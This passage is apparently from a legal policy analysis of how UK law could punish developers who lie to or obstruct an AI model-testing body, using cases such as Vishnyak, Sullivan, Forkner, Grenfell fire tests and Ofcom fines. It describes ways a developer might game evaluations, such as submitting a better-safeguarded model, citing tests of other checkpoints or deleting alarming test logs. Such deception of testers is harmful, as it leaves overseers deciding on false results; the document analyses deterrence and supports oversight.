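Other defendants failed to provide information. The roofer Steven Hendry ignored a request for information after an inspector had ordered him to stop unsafe work. He was fined £400, and HSE obtained a court order requiring him to hand over the information by 1 March 2026. The order was probably more useful to HSE than the fine. SHP's *Unregistered gas installer fined by the HSE* reports that Luke Rodgers, an unregistered gas installer, claimed a qualified friend had done the gas work but wouldn't name him. The company Ellis and Partners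 (Bournemouth) failed to produce documents for an investigation into an apprentice's fall through a roof, according to HSE's *Companies fined after apprentice fell from height installing CCTV*.

Two defendants forged safety documents. HSE prosecuted James Pett, whose company was behind schedule removing asbestos from a block of flats in Brighton. He used an old certificate to fake a new one showing that the final safety check had taken place. HSE also prosecuted Stuart Elmes, who faked a diving medical certificate to get work as an instructor and was caught when a diving school reported it.

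| Defendant | Offence | Fine | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Rodgers, August 2022 | Refusing to name people | £583 | £1,500 |
| David Taylor, August 2023 | Obstruction | £3,000 | £1,935 |
| James Pett, January 2024 | Forged asbestos certificate | £5,000 | Not reported |
| Ellis and Partners, 2025 | Failing to produce documents | £6,000 | £1,200 |
| Steven Hendry, November 2025 | Failing to provide information | £400 | £3,852 |
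| David Lane, January 2026 | Obstruction (two counts) | £3,000 | £6,450 |
| Stuart Elmes, April 2026 | Forged medical certificate | £700 | £2,620 |

Four of the seven paid more in costs than in fines, and none went to prison. None of them committed the offence that matters most for model testing, making a false statement to an inspector under section 33(1)(k). Publicised convictions for that offence are hard to find. One reason may be that an inspector who uncovers a lie has usually also found a safety breach, such as an unsafe roof, that is easier to prove. A testing body might have no other offence to prosecute, because building a dangerous model would not necessarily be a crime.

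Courts have been much harsher when someone covers up a death. Christopher and Robert Brown, who ran a small building firm, sent an employee to fetch safety harnesses after a fatal accident to make it look as though the victim had chosen not to wear one. They also falsified a risk assessment. They went to prison for 20 months for perverting the course of justice and breaking health and safety law, according to WorkNest, a company that sells safety advice.

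Nearly all these defendants were individuals or small firms, and several pleaded guilty. A frontier developer would have better lawyers, more people it could blame and many more documents.

### Konstantin Vishnyak and the deleted WhatsApp

The FCA's first prosecution for destroying documents looked strong. Konstantin Vishnyak, a former banker at VTB Capital, had made about £3.78 million trading shares in six companies that received takeover bids. In September 2018 the authorities arrested him at home on suspicion of insider dealing. He had two iPhones, and he deleted WhatsApp from the second in his bedroom before handing it to a police officer.

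The FCA later dropped the insider-dealing investigation against Vishnyak and two other men. But in September 2019 it charged him under section 177(3)(a) of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which covers destroying documents before an investigator has asked for them. The trial took place at Southwark Crown Court in September 2020. Vishnyak admitted deleting WhatsApp, and the FCA's barrister put it to him that he had done so "under the noses of the police", as NDTV's *Banker Arrested For Insider Trading Walks Free After Deleting WhatsApp* reported.

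Vishnyak said he had instead wanted to hide the phone's record of his chats with Andrei Lugovoi, a Russian politician wanted by British police over the fatal poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, in London in 2006. He told the jury he feared that the authorities would put his family on a watchlist and bug his home, and that he would become a "bargaining chip" between Britain and Russia. His lawyer said the messages were "far more embarrassing" than anything about shares.

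He also argued that he had changed his WhatsApp account in July 2018 because he feared that people in Russia were trying to hack his phone, so by September it held nothing relevant to the investigation. The FCA's expert evidence couldn't disprove this, according to BCLP's *FCA fail to secure conviction in first criminal prosecution* (2020), a law firm's account of the trial. The jury acquitted him after just over three hours.

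Some elements of the offence were easy to prove. Vishnyak plainly knew about the investigation, because he was being arrested. The Act's definition of a document includes information recorded in any form, so deleting an app could count as destroying one. The parties disputed what he thought the messages contained and why he deleted them. The FCA had to prove that he knew or suspected they were relevant to its investigation. Even then, he had a defence if he showed that he did not intend to conceal the facts the documents disclosed from the investigator.

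The Lugovoi story helped him on both points. If he was thinking only about Lugovoi, he may not have thought about shares at all. Bloomberg's *Banker Walks Free From Insider Trading Charge After Deleting WhatsApp* quotes him telling the court, "I wasn't thinking about that". The story also gave the defence a reason for the deletion that had nothing to do with insider dealing, which it needed.

Read literally, though, the defence doesn't fit Vishnyak very well. He did mean to conceal a fact in the messages, his friendship with Lugovoi, presumably from the FCA's investigators as well as anyone else who might read the phone. The defence covers him only if "facts" means facts relevant to the investigation. Juries don't give reasons, so this one may have accepted the defence on that reading, or may have doubted that he thought the messages were relevant.

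Vishnyak's solicitor, Henry Milner, said the prosecution had been "unable to prove otherwise". Proving otherwise was the FCA's main practical problem, because Vishnyak had deleted the messages, which were the best evidence of their contents.

A developer that deleted the logs of an alarming test could give a similar explanation, saying that they contained customers' private conversations, a trade secret, or staff messages that were merely embarrassing. The explanation would be harder to believe if a copy survived on another server, or if the testing body already had a list of the runs. Private motives for destroying something aren't unusual, though BCLP fairly cautions that the facts of Vishnyak's case were too unusual to predict much from. Bloomberg compares the case with that of Charlie Brooks. A jury cleared him of hiding computers, which he said contained pornography, from police investigating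 phone hacking at the *News of the World*.

### Serious Fraud Office notices

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has won a conviction for a similar offence of destroying documents. Richard Kingston, a former managing director at the construction consultancy Sweett Group, disposed of two mobile phones while the SFO was investigating the company for bribery. He was convicted in December 2016 and jailed for 12 months. The SFO charged him under section 2(16) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which has a defence of no intention to conceal in almost the same words as the one available to Vishnyak. Convictions are therefore possible despite the defence, but much depends on whether the jury believes the innocent explanation. The maximum sentence under section 2(16) is seven years, compared with two for the FCA's version.

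The SFO can also send anyone a notice requiring documents, and refusing to comply without a reasonable excuse is a less serious offence. The first person it prosecuted for this was Anna Machkevitch, the daughter of a founder of the mining company Eurasian Natural Resources Corporation (ENRC), according to MLex's *In SFO's pursuit of ENRC founder's daughter, conviction meant everything* (2020). In December 2018 the SFO demanded documents about her father as part of its investigation into suspected bribery and fraud at the company. She wasn't a suspect. She handed over only some of the documents and argued that following legal advice gave her a reasonable excuse.

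In January 2020 a judge convicted her, saying the prosecution had "completely dismantled" the excuse, as Bloomberg's *Billionaire's daughter found guilty in fight with prosecutors* reported. She had supplied the documents after the SFO charged her, but it continued the case. The judge could have sent her to prison for up to six months, but he fined her £800 and ordered her to pay the SFO's costs.

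Southwark Crown Court quashed even that conviction in September 2024, after the SFO offered no evidence against her appeal. ENRC had sued the SFO and Neil Gerrard, ENRC's former solicitor, and the High Court found that senior SFO officers had accepted information from Gerrard knowing that ENRC hadn't authorised him to give it. In December 2023 the court found that the SFO would never have begun its criminal investigation without the SFO's wrongdoing. This undermined her conviction because, as her barristers' chambers explain, the SFO could send her a notice only as part of an investigation (2 Hare Court, 2024).

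RPC's *First conviction under section 2 CJA 1987 overturned* points out that investigations this badly tainted must be very rare. But a testing body would also have to act lawfully itself. If one of its staff unlawfully obtained confidential test results from a developer's employee, the developer would challenge every later demand that relied on them. A power to demand information from every frontier developer, whether or not it was under investigation, would be less open to that challenge.

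### Competition investigations

There seems to be no reported conviction under sections 42 to 44 of the Competition Act 1998, which cover obstructing the CMA, destroying documents and giving false information. Companies do hide evidence from the CMA, however. During a surprise inspection in 2018, a senior employee of the guitar maker Fender's European business concealed notebooks that the CMA wanted. The CMA fined the company £25,000 in 2019 using its civil powers, and nobody faced a criminal trial.

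The main criminal offence in competition law, which applies to individuals who take part in cartels, has a better documented history, but it has led to few prosecutions. In the first 12 years the authorities opened ten formal criminal investigations and prosecuted in only three, according to *Stephen Blake on the UK steel tanks criminal cartel case*, a speech by a senior CMA official. They often dropped cases because dishonesty was too hard to prove. Parliament removed the dishonesty requirement for later cartels, but by 2018 nobody had been prosecuted under the new version, according to Jenkinson (2018), in *United Kingdom National Report*.

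Two of the cartel cases are relevant to model testing. One, about airline fuel surcharges, collapsed during the trial because several thousand documents turned up late and the prosecution couldn't check in time whether the defendants were entitled to see them. Prosecutors in an AI case would have far more material to check, since a single large test can produce millions of lines of logs. Jenkinson notes that the only person convicted in the other case, about concrete drainage products, had signed his company's competition compliance policy. That written promise made it hard for him to claim that he had acted honestly.

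### Ofcom's fines for inaccurate answers

Civil regulators have collected much larger sums without proving that anybody lied. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million for inaccurate figures about its parental controls, which Ofcom had requested for a public report on child safety. TikTok reported its own mistake to Ofcom about three months after sending the figures, but did not supply accurate ones until March 2024. By then Ofcom had published its report without the data.

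In March 2025 Ofcom fined Fenix International, the owner of OnlyFans, £1.05 million for giving it incorrect information about the site's age checks. OnlyFans uses software that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face, and anyone who looks younger than a set threshold must prove their age in another way. Fenix had told Ofcom more than once since 2022 that the threshold was 23, when it was actually 20. It discovered the error in January 2024 and reported it.

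The OnlyFans case is a good match for model testing, because a developer could just as easily tell AISI that a safety filter was at its strictest setting when an outside supplier had configured it differently. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge or recklessness would probably have failed against either company, because both seem to have believed their answers when they gave them. Ofcom had to prove only that the answers were wrong and that the company was responsible for them.

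### The fire tests before Grenfell

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. They had manipulated fire tests and misrepresented the results. A developer could mislead a model tester in very similar ways.

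Celotex made most of the tower's insulation. In early 2014, a wall containing its product failed a large fire test, in which a laboratory builds a mock section of wall and sets it alight. A second wall passed in May, but Celotex had added fire-resistant boards at critical points, and neither the test report nor Celotex's marketing mentioned them. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the private laboratory that ran the test, had been complicit. A developer that gave AISI a model with stronger safeguards than the public version would be doing much the same thing.

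Kingspan, another insulation company, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product that it had since changed, much as an AI developer might rely on tests of a different checkpoint from the one it released. Arconic made the cladding panels, which builders could rivet flat to a wall or fold into hanging trays called cassettes, as they did at Grenfell. Tests in 2004 had shown that the cassettes burned far more fiercely than the riveted panels. Arconic didn't give those results to the private body that certified the panels, and the inquiry found that it had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denies concealing anything. Kingspan has apologised for some of its past conduct but says that it did not cause the fire.

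Some of the best evidence came from people inside the companies. Jonathan Roper, who worked on the Celotex tests in his first job after university, told the inquiry that he had gone along with things that were "completely unethical". Witnesses could speak freely partly because the Attorney General had promised that prosecutors would not use their oral evidence against them. The promise helped the public find out what had happened, but it means the police must prove the same facts from documents and other witnesses.

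An inquiry can't convict anyone. In May 2024 the police said they were investigating 19 companies and organisations and 58 individuals for possible offences including fraud, perverting the course of justice and corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors expected to need until the end of 2026, more than 12 years after the second Celotex test, to decide whom to charge.

Neither the laboratory nor the certifier was a regulator using legal powers, so the information offences in the health and safety, competition and financial services Acts would not have covered lies to them. Fraud fits these lies better than it would fit most lies to AISI, because the companies wanted good test results to sell panels and insulation.

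### Mark Forkner and Boeing's software

In 2022, US prosecutors tried Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, over an alleged lie to a technical assessor, and quickly lost. Forkner dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training pilots would need for the new aircraft. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input. The FAA group understood that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres and agreed to leave it out of the training report. Boeing's engineers then extended it to work at low speeds. After MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, investigators found messages from November 2016 in which Forkner told a colleague that the software was "running rampant" in a flight simulator and that he had "basically lied to the regulators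 (unknowingly)".

The last word of that message was a serious problem for the prosecution, because Forkner hadn't lied when he described the software to the FAA if he didn't yet know about the change. Prosecutors argued that he found out in the simulator and then kept quiet because more training would have cost Boeing money. His lawyers replied that the engineers had never told him about the change and that he was complaining about a faulty simulator. The Texas jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in less than two hours.

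Boeing had admitted a year earlier, in a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A company may have commercial reasons to admit something about an employee that a jury later won't accept. The engineers knew what the software did, but the pilot spoke to the regulator, so an offence that required the speaker to know the truth was hard to prove.

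### Joseph Sullivan and Uber's second hack

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection regulator, was investigating Uber's data security after a hack in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, gave it sworn evidence on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers told him that they had broken into Uber's systems using a similar method. They had taken data on 57 million passengers and drivers.

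Sullivan arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty scheme, which rewards people who report security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Sullivan didn't tell the FTC about the hack, or the Uber lawyers who were dealing with the FTC. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017 and asked about the incident, Sullivan edited the written summary to remove any mention of the data theft.

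A jury in San Francisco convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a crime. The prosecution relied on the false agreements, the edited summary and testimony from people who had taken part, including one of Uber's lawyers, who testified under a promise of immunity, and one of the hackers, who had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave Sullivan three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and warned that the next person in his position should expect custody. An appeal court upheld the convictions in March 2025.

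Sullivan's position was close to that of a safety executive who honestly answers AISI's questions about past incidents, then learns of a serious new one a week later. If the executive hid the new incident, an offence limited to false statements might not cover it, because the earlier answer was honest. Sullivan's crime was concealing information after he had given his answers, while the investigation was still open.

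### What separated the convictions from the failures

Most of the HSE convictions needed little or no proof of what the defendant was thinking. An inspector asked for a document and didn't receive it, and a letter showed when she had asked. In the harder cases, the result usually depended on whether the prosecution could rule out an innocent explanation. Vishnyak offered one involving Lugovoi, and Forkner offered one involving the simulator. Sullivan said he had treated the hack as a bug bounty matter and relied on a company lawyer, but the agreements he had approved contained a statement he knew was false.

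Written records made at the time were important in all three trials, though they didn't always help the prosecution. Sullivan's edits showed the jury what he had chosen to take out. Forkner's messages looked damning in newspaper headlines but were ambiguous when the jury read them in full, and Vishnyak's messages were gone by the time of his trial. A record of what somebody knew is most useful if another person holds a copy and if it was written for a routine purpose, such as logging a test run, rather than as a joke to a colleague.

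Cooperating witnesses help, but they can't make up for weak evidence of the defendant's state of mind. In the steel tanks cartel, one executive pleaded guilty and gave evidence for the prosecution, but the jury still acquitted the other two, who admitted attending the meetings but denied acting dishonestly. A clear duty probably helps prosecutors more. Machkevitch had a notice listing what she must hand over, and the concrete executive had signed a policy, so neither could plausibly claim to have misunderstood. Forkner had to decide for himself whether to go back to the FAA about something he had seen in a simulator, and a jury could easily believe he hadn't realised he needed to.

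## When is a civil penalty better than a criminal offence?

Ofcom was able to fine TikTok and the owner of OnlyFans because it did not have to prove that anybody had lied. A testing body with the same power could deal with most wrong, late or missing answers without a criminal prosecution. It would probably still need a criminal offence for deliberate lies, because fining a company doesn't punish the person who lied, and the fine may be smaller than the company's gain from the lie.

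### Two official reviews

In 2005 ministers asked Richard Macrory, a law professor, to review how regulators punish businesses. *Regulatory Justice* (Macrory, 2006) found that most regulators had few options between a warning letter and a prosecution. Because prosecutions were slow and expensive, many breaches went unpunished, and the fines were often too small to deter businesses. One waste company saved £250,000 by operating without a licence for two years, and a court fined it £25,000.

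Macrory wanted regulators to impose fines themselves, with an appeal to an independent tribunal. He thought a penalty should aim to change the offender's behaviour, take away any profit from the breach, suit the offender, be proportionate to the harm, help to repair that harm where possible, and deter future breaches. He wanted prosecution kept mainly for serious breaches that were deliberate, reckless or repeated, or that had grave consequences such as a death.

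The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010), a consultation paper, proposed using the criminal law only against people who had done something seriously reprehensible. It also proposed that Parliament repeal minor offences wherever a civil penalty would work about as well. Its example was the offence of employing illegal migrants, which led to about one prosecution a year between 1998 and 2004. The Home Office's border agency later gained the power to impose civil penalties instead.

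The Commission proposed that individuals who give a regulator wrong information, or none, should face prosecution only if they acted knowingly or recklessly. It reasoned that a misleading statement about safety in a licence application is only remotely connected to any injury it might eventually cause, so the law should require greater fault before treating it as a crime.

These proposals never became final recommendations. In May 2024 the Law Commission's project page still listed their status as "Analysis of responses". By then the Commission had also helped design the nominated individual's liability for self-driving vehicles, under which the individual can be liable without knowing that an answer was false. This liability is hard to reconcile with the 2010 paper.

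### How well do civil penalties work?

Civil penalties work very well for some duties, such as filing documents on time. Companies House, which keeps the register of UK companies, introduced automatic fines for late accounts in June 1992. In 1991, 86% of companies had complied. The rate rose to 92% as soon as the fines began and later to about 96%, according to figures Companies House gave Macrory. Companies House knows exactly which accounts are late, and a testing body that demands a checkpoint by 1 March will know on 2 March whether it has arrived. But the testing body may never find out that a figure in the accompanying letter was false.

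The lower civil standard of proof helps the regulator when it is unclear what happened. It helps less in the hardest cases, where the parties mostly agree on what happened but disagree about what somebody knew. In those cases, the bigger advantage is that many civil schemes don't require the regulator to prove knowledge. A very large civil fine brings some of the protections of a criminal trial. In *Napp* (2002), a tribunal accepted that competition fines count as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. It kept the civil standard of proof but said the evidence had to be strong and compelling.

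Prosecutions and civil penalties can both be slow. The Environment Agency and HSE told Macrory that many cases took most of a year to get from discovery to prosecution, and Vishnyak's verdict came two years after his arrest. Ofcom took 14 months to fine the owner of OnlyFans after the company had found its own error. Neither process would help a testing body when a launch is ten days away. It would need daily fines or, better still, the power to delay the release.

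The size of the fine is a more convincing advantage of civil penalties. Jeremy Horder, who led the project for the Law Commission (2010), said they were "not a soft option" because they could exceed what a court would impose. Macrory would have set no upper limit on larger penalties, so that a regulator could always take away the whole profit from a breach. Parliament has usually set a limit, often a percentage of turnover. It did so in competition law when it replaced the criminal offence of refusing to answer with a civil penalty.

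### What prosecution adds

Most obviously, a criminal offence adds the threat of prison, which only individuals can face. A company's shareholders pay its fines, so a manager who lies to protect a launch date may lose nothing. The Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, warned Macrory that a deliberately dishonest firm might treat civil fines as a cost of doing business. The British Retail Consortium said much the same about rogue traders. Both were arguing against giving regulators new powers to fine their members, but their point is fair.

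Prosecution also carries more stigma than a civil penalty, if Parliament uses it sparingly. Macrory found that in some industries a conviction had become a routine business event, perhaps because courts convicted careless firms and dishonest ones of the same offences. This is an argument for keeping honest mistakes in model testing out of the criminal law, because a conviction for lying would look much less serious if half the large developers had a conviction for a mislabelled file.

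Others thought the reviews went too far. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition and consumer regulator, objected in a response published by the Law Commission (2015) that allowing prosecution only after everything else had failed would remove a real deterrent. Tombs and Whyte, in *Corporate or criminal?*, also warned of the dangers of prosecuting companies less.

A regulator that depends on companies' own reports has a further reason not to rely on fines to deter lying. Everyone can see when a developer releases a model before it is allowed to, so the regulator can raise the fine until developers stop. But when a developer lies about a test, the regulator usually doesn't know and bases its decision on the false figure. Once it suspects that some figures are false, it also has to trust honest developers less. Fining the few liars it catches, perhaps two years later, doesn't correct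 the decisions it based on the other lies.

A conviction wouldn't repair them either, but the threat of one makes it clearer to staff that lying is forbidden. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) offers some evidence that this matters. It found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. The fines were tiny and the parents weren't companies, so the study can't show how a company would respond to a £100 million penalty.

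### How do AI laws elsewhere punish false statements?

The EU, California and New York all penalise false statements by AI developers, and all three do it with fines.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what a UK testing body would need. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, or for refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no power to prosecute anyone, so the absence of a criminal penalty is weak evidence of how seriously European legislators viewed lying.

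The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban covers both public statements and statements to officials. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless developer can still break the law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

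The maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers are under the same ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but apparently face no penalty for breaking it.

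From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow the state's attorney general to sue a large developer that fails to file a required report or makes a false statement. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the predecessor of SB 53, included a criminal penalty. It required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the developer had complied with the law. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, removed the perjury penalty that August, as part of changes that the Los Angeles Times (2024) said made the bill more likely to pass the Assembly. The bill passed, but the governor vetoed it.

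None of the three laws creates a crime, but American legislators have less need to create one. Under a general federal law, anyone who knowingly tells a federal agency a material lie risks up to five years in prison, even if they had no duty to tell the agency anything. A developer that deliberately misled the US government's model testers would probably commit this offence, although that testing is voluntary too. New York also has a general offence of knowingly filing a false document with a public office. Britain has no equivalent of the federal law, so if Parliament copied only the fines in these AI laws, lying to the testing body would carry less legal risk than lying to its American counterpart.

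The UK government seems to prefer regulation to criminal offences, at least for chatbots. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain harmful content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) says the government wanted to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services instead. That debate was about building a harmful product, and someone could consistently oppose making that a crime but support an offence of lying about a product.

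### Would a fine deter a developer from lying?

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the legal maximums. A developer with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion would make an extra £60 million by releasing a model three weeks early, but can do so only by lying to the testing body. The lie has a 20% chance of being discovered. If it is discovered, the regulator has a 75% chance of proving a breach to the civil standard, so the overall chance of a fine is 15%.

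| Maximum fine | Amount | Average cost of lying | Average result of lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, $1 million | Under £1 million | Under £0.2 million | Gain of almost £60 million |
| Competition Act, 1% of turnover | £100 million | £15 million | Gain of £45 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | £300 million | £45 million | Gain of £15 million |
| Online Safety Act, 10% of turnover | £1 billion | £150 million | Loss of £90 million |

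The lie is no longer profitable once the fine reaches £400 million, or 4% of turnover. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Ofcom's fines on TikTok and the owner of OnlyFans were both under £2 million. The fine needed also depends heavily on the chance of discovery, which nobody knows. It would be £1.6 billion if that chance were 5%, but £100 million if it were 80%. Keeping sealed copies of tested checkpoints might therefore deter more lies than a much larger fine would, by making discovery more likely.

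The vice-president who signs the false answer will get a £100,000 bonus if the model launches on time, and the company's fine costs her nothing. Suppose the lie has a 20% chance of coming to light, prosecutors then have a 25% chance of proving that she knew about it, and half of those convicted go to prison. Her chance of conviction is 5% and her chance of prison is 2.5%. If a conviction would cost her £1 million in future earnings, her expected loss is £50,000, so lying still leaves her £50,000 better off on average. But she will refuse to sign if avoiding prison is worth more than £2 million to her, as it may well be to someone that well paid.

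Even a small chance of prison can deter an employee, because she bears the risk while the company gets most of the gain. The company could offer her a bigger bonus, but then somebody else would have to know why, and might later give evidence.

Parliament could instead let the regulator ban her from senior jobs in the industry, as the FCA can ban people from working in finance. If the regulator could prove her lie to the civil standard in half the cases that came to light, her chance of a ban would be 10%. A ban that cost her £1 million would then cancel out the bonus without the threat of prison. A ban therefore seems a serious alternative to prosecution for someone who works in London, though it would matter much less to someone whose career is in San Francisco.

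The calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the power to suspend a model. Suspension may matter most, because a regulator with that power could remove the three weeks' gain directly by taking the model off the market for a month.

### Would criminal powers spoil AISI's work?

AISI gets much of its information because developers' engineers choose to help. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by outside researchers and the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argued that AISI should become an independent statutory technical body, but not a regulator, because enforcing rules would undermine its trusted position. The paper proposed that AISI monitor compliance and report on it publicly, and that others enforce the rules. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though the editors say contributors don't necessarily endorse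 all of it.

The objection has some force. A testing body with legal powers would still need help from the developer's engineers to draw out a model's full capabilities. If a wrong answer could lead to prison, the company's lawyers would want to check every message, and a question that an engineer now answers in ten minutes might take a week.

Testing and enforcement can sit in different bodies, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also calls for a regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. The Tony Blair Institute's paper accepts that the UK may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI, and suggests that ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence until then.

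However, formal separation may not reassure developers much. If AISI's notes can lead to a penalty, a developer's lawyers will be careful about what goes into them, whoever imposes it. The paper's interim arrangement has this weakness. It also risks making enforcement political, as the paper acknowledges.

Air accident investigation offers a better model. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash but cannot fine or prosecute anyone. Obstructing its inspectors is still a crime. The branch also cannot give witnesses' statements to the police unless the High Court allows it. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, Sussex Police asked for the branch's material. The court released cockpit footage but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators.

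A technical body can therefore be backed by criminal law without becoming an enforcer. A similar rule for AISI could prevent honest answers from being used in other cases while still allowing prosecution for lies. Honest engineers would then have less to fear from talking to AISI than they do now.

The paper also says that fines have limited impact on companies' behaviour, but gives no evidence. Even so, it says the bill should include enforcement powers as a signal to developers. If fines do have limited impact on companies, the case for penalties on individuals is stronger.

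### Will staff write less down?

Fear of legal trouble makes people careful about what they put in writing, even when no criminal offence is involved. For years Google trained staff to avoid certain words in messages and to copy in lawyers, and by default it deleted many internal chats after 24 hours. In 2024 the judge in the US government's civil competition case against the company said he was taken aback by how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Personal criminal liability would presumably make employees even more cautious.

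An offence that requires knowledge gives people a reason not to write messages saying that a result looks alarming, and those messages are the best evidence of what the company knew. Test logs would mostly be unaffected, because software writes them automatically and engineers need them. A due diligence defence gives companies a reason to keep records, because a company can't easily prove that it checked its figures without records of the checks.

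The law can also protect people who correct their own mistakes. Under UK tax law, someone who carelessly understates their tax normally faces a penalty of up to 30% of the tax lost, but it can fall to nothing if they own up before the tax authority has started asking. If the error was deliberate, owning up early can reduce the penalty to 20% of the tax, or 30% if the person also concealed the error. Someone who makes an innocent mistake, discovers it later and doesn't take reasonable steps to report it is then treated as careless.

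That last rule would suit model testing, since a developer may learn of an incident only after honestly telling AISI that there had been none. Ofcom fined TikTok and the owner of OnlyFans after they reported their own errors, so a company that finds a mistake nobody else has noticed might reasonably hesitate to report it. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more, but the provision doesn't give them any protection for doing so.

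Someone who expects to get away with a lie would have little reason to use protected correction. It helps more when a colleague discovers the lie, because the company can then report it without facing the full penalty. The protection would have to end once the testing body started asking questions, as it does in tax law. Otherwise a developer could lie, launch the model, and correct the record only if somebody became suspicious.

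## Which conduct in model testing should be a crime?

The most detailed UK proposal for offences is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would make it an offence to mislead or obstruct officials. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. Its main aim is to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or sidelining the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. An earlier House of Lords bill, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, would set up an AI authority, but none of its nine clause headings mentions an offence.

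Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that over 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, but the government does not support it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 bills for second reading, normally a bill's first debate, on Friday 13 November. MPs rarely get far down such a list. When time runs out, a single call of "Object" postpones a bill to another Friday. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records this happening to several bills. MPs probably didn't debate Sobel's bill on 13 November, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate due on 19 November as the Commons chamber's first on regulating advanced AI.

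Backbench bills can reach this stage without a full text, according to Parallel Parliament, so any later version of Sobel's bill may differ from the draft ControlAI published beforehand. The draft is still useful, because ministers could adopt its information offences without the ban. The government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

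### Would the draft cover a lie told during an inspection?

Clause 19 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* makes it an offence to provide false or misleading information under section 12 or 13 in order to conceal something relevant to the Act. It is also an offence to destroy, alter or conceal information that those sections require. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

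Clause 12 would require companies that supply or control a large share of computing power in the UK to keep a register of their customers and send the Home Secretary regular returns. A cloud company that hid a big customer would commit the offence. Clause 13 covers developers but contains no duty to report information. It requires ministers to make regulations on precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Unless those regulations added a duty to report, a developer would have little opportunity to lie under clause 13.

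Under clause 25, an inspector could demand explanations, get access to an AI system, let outside experts test it, and require any technical help reasonably needed for an effective evaluation. The inspector could also stop the developer from watching the tests or keeping the results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them. Under clause 30, anyone who refuses to comply without a reasonable excuse, or who intentionally obstructs the inspector, could go to prison for up to two years, but neither clause mentions false answers.

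Suppose an inspector asks why a model's hacking score fell by half between two checkpoints, and an engineer invents a reason. Clause 19 doesn't apply, because the inspector asked under clause 25. A prosecutor could charge obstruction instead. In *Rice v Connolly*, the court contrasted a man's refusal to answer a constable's questions with telling a false story, which nobody has a right to do. The prosecutor could also argue that a false explanation isn't the explanation the inspector required. One of these arguments would probably succeed against a deliberate lie. But obstruction must be intentional, so it wouldn't cover a reckless answer. It also protects only inspectors, so lying to AISI's staff might not count as obstruction if the Home Secretary engaged them to run the tests.

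The gap looks accidental, as the draft has other errors, such as a penalty for an offence under section 13(7), which contains no offence. Adding clause 25 to the list in clause 19 would close most of the gap. The draft also provides only for conviction in the Crown Court, so a jury would have to hear even minor cases, such as a receptionist keeping an inspector waiting for an hour.

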